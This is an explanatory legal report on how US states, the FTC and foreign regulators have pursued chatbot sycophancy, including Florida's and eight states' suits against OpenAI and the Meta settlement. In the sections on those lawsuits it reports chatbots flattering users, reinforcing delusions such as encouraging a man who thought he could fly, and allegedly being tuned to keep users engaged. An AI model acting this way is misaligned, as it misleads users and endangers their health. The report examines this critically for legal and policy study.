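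More recent rulings have given states more room to regulate. In 2025 a federal appeals court left most of California's law on addictive feeds for minors in place, partly because the trade group challenging it had not shown that such feeds are generally expressive. But the court blocked a rule about hiding "like" counts because it considered the rule content-based. In February 2026 a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the state's case over TikTok's allegedly addictive features, rejecting the company's claim to immunity under Section 230, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026).

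A useful rough test for chatbots is whether an inspector could check compliance without reading the conversations. Orders further down the table depend more on what the chatbot writes.

| Possible order | What the inspector checks | Likely result under the First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Stop advertising "honest advice" | Adverts and test results | Allowed if the claim is misleading |
| Publish results of a standard flattery test | The published figure | Allowed if the test is sound and the figure uncontroversial |
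| Turn off memory by default | Product settings | Good prospects |
| Stop using retention as a training signal | Training records | Good prospects, but untested |
| Give both sides of a quarrel the same verdict | Pairs of replies | Uncertain |
| Avoid excessive praise of children | Individual replies | Doubtful without better evidence of harm |
| Disagree with at least 30% of users' plans | The opinion in each reply | Almost certainly struck down |

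A ban on using retention as a training signal looks like product regulation because it leaves a company free to make its chatbot as agreeable as it likes by other means. The company just couldn't reward the model for bringing people back, whatever the model said to them. An order to disagree more would require the chatbot to express particular opinions. To meet a quota for disagreement, the company would have to make the chatbot criticise some sound business plans, even though nobody believed the criticism.

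However, the inspection test can mislead, because a government can control speech by regulating what goes into it. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions in their marketing. The law regulated data, but the state's aim was to make the marketing less persuasive. A limit on training signals would be vulnerable to a similar challenge if legislators said they had passed it because chatbots agree with people too much. It would be safer if they had evidence that training chatbots to retain users produces compulsive use, and if the limit applied equally to a chatbot that kept people talking by arguing with them.

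A design order can also turn into a speech order if it sets a target for the result. An order to remove the thumbs-up signal leaves the replies to the company, but an order to retrain the chatbot until it corrects 80% of mistakes dictates part of what it says. Of the possible court orders against OpenAI that theinnovationattorney lists, restructuring how the product keeps people engaged would mostly regulate design, while prescribing its responses to people in distress would regulate speech. The second order could still survive in a narrow form, such as a requirement to provide a crisis line's number, because preventing suicide is a far stronger interest than preventing undeserved praise.

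### Would state laws survive federal pre-emption?

A state rule that satisfies the First Amendment can still fail if federal law overrides it. By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a general law blocking state AI rules. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts to block such rules over the past year were an executive order, a White House framework and the FTC's proposed policy statement.

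President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. It created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. But federal pressure can lead a state to change its law without a court ruling. The order singled out Colorado's AI Act, as Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes, and Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits against it.

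The FTC argues that the original Colorado law was "impliedly preempted" because it appeared to force companies to alter their models' output. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF reply that the FTC has identified no state law that requires deception. A law against flattery would hardly require it.

Congress is the more serious threat to state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a bipartisan draft in June proposed overriding state AI laws for three years. The narrower FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. It would preserve generally applicable law, rules for companies that deploy AI, and protections for minors.

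As drafted, the bill would therefore preserve general consumer law, including the statute Florida sued under. It would probably also preserve California's protections for children. A state law requiring developers to publish flattery scores for adult chatbots would be more likely to be preempted, because a court could classify it as risk transparency. The bill may change, since one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November that more protective state laws should stand. Democrats take control of the House in January, but the bill would still need approval from the Senate and the president.

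### Free expression in Europe

European law also protects free expression, under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. But it has no equivalent of the American rule that content-based restrictions are nearly always invalid. A restriction must have a clear legal basis, serve a legitimate aim such as protecting health, and be proportionate. Courts give governments more leeway over commercial expression than over political debate.

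A European court could therefore uphold a rule against flattery in a chatbot sold for health advice but reject the same rule for political conversations. Vague wording would be a problem because companies must be able to foresee what the law forbids. Platform immunity probably wouldn't help companies any more than it does in the US, since the EU's protection for hosting services covers information that users provide.

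### Should the state decide how agreeable a chatbot is?

Adults are free to read newspapers that share their politics, commission flattering portraits and keep friends who always take their side. It is not obvious why a regulator should interfere when they choose a chatbot that flatters them. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF ask readers to imagine the FTC ordering newspapers to change their editorial practices or carry a disclaimer because they had put ideology ahead of accuracy. They also warn that a future Commission could use the same power over what chatbots say about vaccines or climate science. A power to punish flattery carries the same danger, because the government may see a chatbot that agrees with one of its critics as sycophantic.

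The First Amendment restrains governments because they have powers that companies lack. Defenders of regulation sometimes point out in reply that companies already decide how agreeable a chatbot is, but a company can't fine its competitors for being too agreeable, and its customers can leave.

A more convincing answer is that a rule against secretly tuning a chatbot to favour "yes" would enforce the user's choice rather than the regulator's preference about how chatbots talk. The woman who asks whether her café is a sound investment has chosen frank advice. If the company has tuned its chatbot to favour "yes" and hasn't told her, she gets something else but believes she got what she wanted. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study often made the same mistake. The FTC's proposal could support a rule against such hidden tuning.

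That answer justifies requiring truthful adverts, clear disclosure and a plain-speaking mode that works, but not taking a flattering companion away from an adult who knows what it is and wants it anyway. The case is harder when someone is becoming delusional and would choose the flattering version because it confirms the delusion. The state can then argue that it is protecting the person's health, but strict scrutiny would require much better evidence that flattery causes the harm than researchers have produced so far.

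## Who has taken action so far, and with what result?

No public authority appears to have won a ruling, fine or settlement over a chatbot's flattery itself. American states have come closest. Since December 2025, their attorneys general have called flattery a dark pattern, demanded OpenAI's documents about it and cited it in lawsuits that mainly accuse the company of something else. Authorities in other countries have punished makers of companion chatbots over their data practices and age checks. The largest sums have come from cases about older designs, such as Amazon's subscription pages and Instagram's feed.

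### The letter of December 2025

On 9 December 2025, a bipartisan group of state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the makers of Replika and Character.AI. The attorneys general called these outputs dark patterns that subvert or impair people's autonomy, a description close to the wording of California's privacy law. They cited the DarkBench study by Kran and colleagues, although flattery was the least common of the six behaviours it measured.

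Their definitions are so broad that no company could promise to avoid everything they cover. A model is sycophantic when it "single-mindedly pursues human approval", for example by flattering users, validating their doubts or fuelling their anger. A delusional output is anything false or likely to mislead, which includes every factual mistake.

The attorneys general were more careful in explaining the cause. They wrote that giving human ratings too much influence, for instance by rewarding thumbs-up clicks, can make a model more sycophantic in ways "unintended by the developer". Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, signed the letter, and six months later he alleged in court that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose. The two statements are compatible, since the letter describes only what can happen, but OpenAI's lawyers will probably quote the letter.

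The attorneys general's letter made 16 demands and asked the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026. The demands included testing for sycophancy before release, keeping revenue out of decisions about model safety, and judging executives on safety as well as growth. Some of these would have been useful at OpenAI in April 2025. According to OpenAI employees, the company released an update that month after a test showed that more people came back each day, despite a warning about the update's tone. An executive with no stake in how many people came back might have decided differently.

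Other demands seem impractical. One was to train everyone who rates a model's answers in the company's policy on sycophancy, which makes sense for paid raters but not for hundreds of millions of users clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Another was to notify users exposed to potentially harmful flattery. If all excessive praise counted as potentially harmful, GPT-5.4 users would have to get a notice after about one reply in seven, based on Vennemeyer and colleagues' figures.

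The letter's main legal effect was to put 13 companies on notice, since it could not order them to do anything. In a state like Florida, where penalties depend on what a company should have known, none of them can now easily claim that it was unaware of the problem of flattery.

A month later, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI, under consumer-protection and privacy law over the app's risks to children. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the suit as a template that other states could adapt to their own statutes. The approach suits an app sold for companionship, because the state can compare what the company told families about the app with what its characters said to children. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant whose maker advertises it for tasks such as working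 with spreadsheets.

### Florida's ten counts

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint makes ten legal claims, called counts. Each count incorporates all the factual allegations, so the passages about flattery formally support every one. But no count names sycophancy, and none is based on it alone.

| Count | Conduct at its centre | What flattery could add |
|---|---|---|
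| 1. Unfair practices | Dangerous design, weak age checks, false assurances | An example of a feature that promotes compulsive use |
| 2. Unconscionable practices | Similar conduct, plus take-it-or-leave-it terms | The same example |
| 3. Deceptive practices | Claims that ChatGPT is safe, capable and well tested | One reason its advice is unreliable |
| 4. Unfair practices based on children's privacy rules | Collecting data from under-13s without parental consent | Almost nothing |
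| 5 and 6. Negligence and gross negligence | Careless design, testing and warnings | A fault that better testing might have caught |
| 7. Defective design | Suggestions of self-harm or violence, cognitive decline, teenage addiction | A feature OpenAI could have reduced |
| 8. Failure to warn | The same dangers, without warnings | Another risk to disclose |
| 9. Fraudulent misrepresentation | The claim that ChatGPT keeps teenagers "safe by default" | Little, unless it made ChatGPT unsafe for them |
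| 10. Public nuisance | All of the above | Whatever it adds to the other counts |

The first count is probably the best basis for an argument about flattery. The Florida Attorney General cites a state decision under which a practice is unfair if it offends public policy and is immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous "or substantially injurious". The word "or" suggests Florida might not need to measure the injury. As a precaution, the complaint also alleges everything the stricter, federal-style test requires.

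Two of the unfair practices listed under that count come close to describing flattery. One is offering features that promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use". Flattery would qualify if Florida could show that it had this effect, but the best trial so far found only a small increase in people's reliance on a flattering chatbot. The other is offering a product that pretends to have human emotions in order to win users' trust. This covers only some flattery, because a chatbot can flatter people without pretending to feel anything.

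The deception count relies on OpenAI's advertising and public statements. Florida quotes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" and describes adverts in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business. None of the advertising it quotes promises impartial advice. Florida could still argue that a chatbot that agrees with customers' mistakes does not act like the experts Altman described. But ChatGPT's invented court cases undermine the same claims and are much easier to prove, since judges have fined lawyers for citing them.

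Under the design count, Florida argues that OpenAI could have built ChatGPT without its harmful features. That is easier to show for flattery than for most faults, because OpenAI later released models that validated users less. However, the count's list of dangers that ordinary consumers would not expect doesn't include flattery.

Florida's complaint also has a problem with dates. It says that five people used GPT-4o "to devastating effect", including Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. To show that the model was sycophantic, it quotes OpenAI's admission that an update had been "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI began releasing that update on 24 April 2025. According to the complaint, Raine died on the day Altman gave a TED interview, and the recording it cites is dated 15 April, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. Allan Brooks, another of the five, began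 his conversation about a week after OpenAI had withdrawn the update.

Florida can answer that GPT-4o flattered people before and after the April update, and Altman's remark about "the last couple of" updates supports this. But it would need evidence about the versions these people used.

The complaint's examples also describe quite different behaviour. Eugene Torres, an accountant, asked what would happen if he believed he could fly and jumped from a 19-storey building. ChatGPT allegedly told him that he would not fall if he "truly, wholly believed" it, which is a very dangerous form of agreement. But the complaint also quotes ChatGPT insulting Joshua Enneking, another of the five, who died by suicide, and making the model less flattering would not have prevented those insults.

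Florida is asking the court for a general order against practices that break the consumer law, an end to misleading statements about risk, detailed limits on collecting children's data, and damages and penalties. It doesn't ask for any specific change to ChatGPT's flattery, so it could win the case and still have to argue about whether the order covers a chatbot that agrees too much.

Uthmeier said the penalties could total billions of dollars, according to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026). At the maximum of $10,000 each, a billion dollars would require 100,000 violations. ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, so the figure is possible if the court counts violations by user and much less likely if it counts them by advert. When Florida sued, its Attorney General said a separate criminal investigation into ChatGPT's conversations with the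 gunman in the Florida State University shooting was ongoing.

OpenAI's public reply, quoted in Benzinga's *Florida takes OpenAI to court claims ChatGPT endangers users*, was about children. The company cited parental tools, age prediction and a more protective version of ChatGPT for minors and for users whose age it can't confirm. Those measures respond to a large part of the complaint but do little for someone like Brooks, an adult whose trouble came from being told he was a genius.

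### The subpoena and the eight suits of October

On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. Harvey (2026) reports in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* that the subpoena demands records on advertising, how the company keeps users engaged, and how it handles consumer and health data. It also covers ChatGPT's sycophancy and its treatment of minors and older people.

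Although a subpoena is not an accusation, this one may matter more for flattery than Florida's lawsuit. Florida infers OpenAI's purpose mainly from what ChatGPT wrote. The subpoena could turn up A/B test results, launch approvals and staff messages that would show whether anyone connected flattery with return visits. States usually keep such material confidential during an investigation, so the public may see it only if the case goes to court.

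Eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. It is not clear that they used anything from the subpoena. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share the same lawyers and that large parts of the complaints are identical. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, but concern about flattery is not especially partisan, as Democrats in Massachusetts and New Jersey had helped lead the December letter.

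The main charge is that OpenAI claimed ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. Arizona's announcement is titled *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. A second charge is that the company collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

Bernard and Hendrix write that in these suits, the states cite the sycophancy of some OpenAI models, and their imitation of human emotion, as evidence that the company was manipulating users to increase engagement and dependency. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping to plan attacks.

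This is a sensible use of the evidence on flattery. The states only have to prove that agreement made people more likely to believe bad advice, not that it is harmful in itself. Experiments support part of this, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' study trusted the flattering model more. But if a court found that OpenAI had lied about safety, it might never need to rule on flattery.

The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT as well as penalties and damages. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. The courts could easily spend more time on that demand than on the chatbot's tone.

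OpenAI again replied by describing its protections for teenagers, including parental controls and break reminders. It conceded that "no system can be perfect", and said it wanted policies that apply to the entire industry, "not just one company". Industry-wide policies are a fair request, because other companies' models also flatter users and the December letter went to 12 other companies. But this is a weak legal defence, since violations by other companies would not excuse any by OpenAI.

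California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI alleges that the company made deceptive safety claims and developed models that could put the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). It should not be counted as a flattery case, although a ruling on what OpenAI may say about safety could help the other states.

### What the FTC has done

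The FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. The FTC issued the orders under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such a study can produce a public report or leads for later cases, but it can't itself result in a fine.

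The Federal Trade Commission was divided over an earlier attempt at enforcement. In January 2025 it referred a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department, citing risks to young users. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the chairman, dissented. He argued that the complaint misread section 5 of the FTC Act and conflicted with the First Amendment.

The FTC has been much more successful with conventional dark patterns. In December 2022 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million in refunds over allegations that confusing buttons led players to make purchases by accident, for example when they were trying to wake the game from sleep mode. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $1.5 billion to customers and a $1 billion penalty over allegations that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel.

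In both cases, the FTC could use charges on customers' cards to identify who had paid and how much. A flattery case lacks such a record. Amazon's penalty was also possible only because a specific federal law covers online subscriptions. No comparable law covers flattering adults.

### Privacy cases and addictive design abroad

Italy has taken the best-known action against a companion chatbot. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered Luka, the American maker of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, and in April 2025 it fined the company €5 million. The grounds were that Luka had no valid legal basis for using people's data, gave them inadequate information about it, and had no working age check. The fine did not depend on whether Replika flattered its users, although some people cite it as a penalty for emotional manipulation.

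In 2021, South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab about 103 million won for training its chatbot Lee Luda on people's private messages without proper consent. Britain's data protection regulator issued a preliminary notice to Snap in 2023 over its risk assessment for My AI, and closed the case in 2024 after Snap improved the assessment. In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator sent legal notices to four companion-chatbot providers, requiring them to explain how they protect children from sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. Each case concerned something a regulator can check without deciding how agreeable a chatbot should be.

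British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, probably over the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge. According to Florida's complaint, the shooter had talked extensively with ChatGPT. If the case is about the shooting, it is closer to the claims about planning violence than to those about flattery.

The European Commission's cases on addictive design concern social media, but they indicate how it might handle engagement-driven chatbots. It opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act against TikTok in February 2024 and Meta in May 2024. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It objected in part that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users. The Commission could therefore build a case on the inadequate assessment without proving that the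 app had injured a particular person.

A smaller TikTok case moved much faster. In April 2024 the Commission challenged a programme in the TikTok Lite app that rewarded people with points for watching videos. TikTok agreed to withdraw the programme from the EU, and the Commission made that promise binding 105 days after opening the case. TikTok could remove the rewards without rebuilding the app. Flattery is harder to remove from a chatbot, unless its maker still has an older, less flattering version.

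### Why the easier charges come first

The table compares the main actions. The sums for pending cases are what the authority could seek, not what it has won.

| Authority and date | Law | Conduct | Flattery named? | Stage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general to 13 companies, December 2025 | Various state laws | Sycophantic and delusional outputs | Yes | Letter with demands | None |
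| Kentucky against Character.AI, January 2026 | State consumer and privacy law | Risks to children | Not the main charge | Lawsuit filed | None yet |
| Florida against OpenAI, June 2026 | State consumer law, negligence, product liability, nuisance | Unsafe design and false assurances | Yes, in the facts but not in any count | Lawsuit filed | Up to $10,000 per wilful violation |
| 42 states to OpenAI, June 2026 | State investigative powers | Engagement, data, treatment of minors | Yes | Subpoena | None |
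| Eight states against OpenAI, October 2026 | Mainly state consumer law | False safety claims, children's data | Yes, as evidence of manipulation | Lawsuits filed | Penalties and damages sought |
| FTC and Epic Games, December 2022 | FTC Act | Accidental purchases | No | Settled | $245 million |
| FTC and Amazon, September 2025 | FTC Act and online subscription law | Unwanted Prime subscriptions | No | Settled | $2.5 billion |
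| Italy and Luka, April 2025 | EU data protection law | No legal basis, poor notice, no age check | No | Fined | €5 million |
| European Commission and TikTok, February 2026 | Digital Services Act | Addictive design | No | Preliminary finding | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| State attorneys general and Meta, August 2026 | Mainly state consumer law and children's privacy law | Alleged harm to children | No | Settled | $12 billion, up to $17.1 billion |

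Flattery comes up mostly in cases that are still in their early stages, and in none that have finished. This is partly because the subject attracted little legal attention before April 2025. The states sued Meta in October 2023 and settled 34 months later. If the October 2026 suits against OpenAI take as long, they will end in August 2029, long after ChatGPT's present models have been retired.

The other reason is that flattery is harder to prove. Italy needed to show that an app had no age check, which an official can confirm by downloading it. To win a case over flattery, a state would need to show how often a chatbot flatters people, that this is too often, and that the flattery harmed them or misled them about something that mattered. An attorney general who can sue over a false safety claim will naturally do that instead.

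The authorities' powers also shape what they choose to pursue. A data protection authority can stop a service quickly, but only on data protection grounds. State attorneys general can ask for penalties that add up across millions of users, so they have more reason than the FTC to try a new legal theory. They also face voters, who are likely to care more about teenagers' deaths than about bad advice on business plans. That may explain why the suits focus much more on suicides and shootings, where flattery is only one of several possible causes, than on ordinary advice, where the experimental evidence is better.

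### What the Meta settlement won

Meta's settlement with the states shows that a case about product design can achieve a lot without a ruling. Four states began a jury trial against the company in Oakland on 18 August 2026, accusing it of harming children through Instagram and Facebook. Eight days later, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Others count 51. The company denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

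In its multistate settlement, Meta guaranteed $12 billion and will owe about $5 billion more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent obligations. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) counts both amounts and Texas's separate $1 billion deal in its total of about $18 billion. Florida refused to join and accused the other states of settling for "peanuts", so its attorney general may be equally hard to satisfy in the OpenAI case.

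The settlement's design changes are more relevant to chatbots than the money. *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block on use from midnight to 6 a.m., silenced notifications while school is in session, and the option of a feed that isn't personalised. Meta will also hide teenagers' "like" counts by default, but it will keep infinite scroll.

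A settlement with a chatbot company could include terms similar to Meta's, such as time limits and memory that is off by default. As with the rules written for chatbots, the memory limits would probably reduce flattery more than the time limits. None of Meta's terms is a model for the harder task of making a chatbot disagree when it should.

The auditor may be the most useful part to copy. Meta must give an independent auditor access to its staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. At a chatbot company, someone with that access could compare how often each version flatters users and see which one the company chose to release. Meta must draw up a plan to fix any material weakness, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute expects that the states will have to keep the reports confidential. Outside researchers would then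 not learn whether the measures worked.

A settlement can also include terms that a court might not allow a state to impose. Meta agreed to hide "like" counts a year after a federal appeals court blocked California's rule about them. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls such deals an apparent "work-around" for the First Amendment and objects that the public has no real chance to challenge them. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports similar criticism from others.

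This could be the easiest way for states to get rules on flattery, because a company can promise to correct 80% of its users' mistakes even if no court could order it to. But it is worrying that a standard negotiated in private would reflect whatever the company and a few state officials found acceptable at the time.

The standard might also spread to other companies. Meta (2026) publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, and the states receive more money if its rivals do. A month later, TikTok settled with Alabama for $116.2 million, plus another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. Keller found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors. OpenAI already says it wants industry-wide policies, so it might find a similar clause attractive.

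No jury decided whether Instagram's design harmed children or whether the First Amendment protected it, so a state suing OpenAI can't cite the Meta settlement as precedent on either question. Individuals and school districts still have to prove their own claims against Meta. Haley Hinkle of the campaign group Fairplay argues that by asking a court to approve the terms, Meta has admitted that the law can regulate platform design, but a company can accept a condition without conceding that anyone had the right to demand it.

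Both Amazon and Meta settled within days of the start of a trial, when executives were about to testify or damaging evidence was coming out. OpenAI may well do the same. The states could then get money and a ChatGPT that flatters users less, while the test results and staff messages from April 2025 remain confidential.
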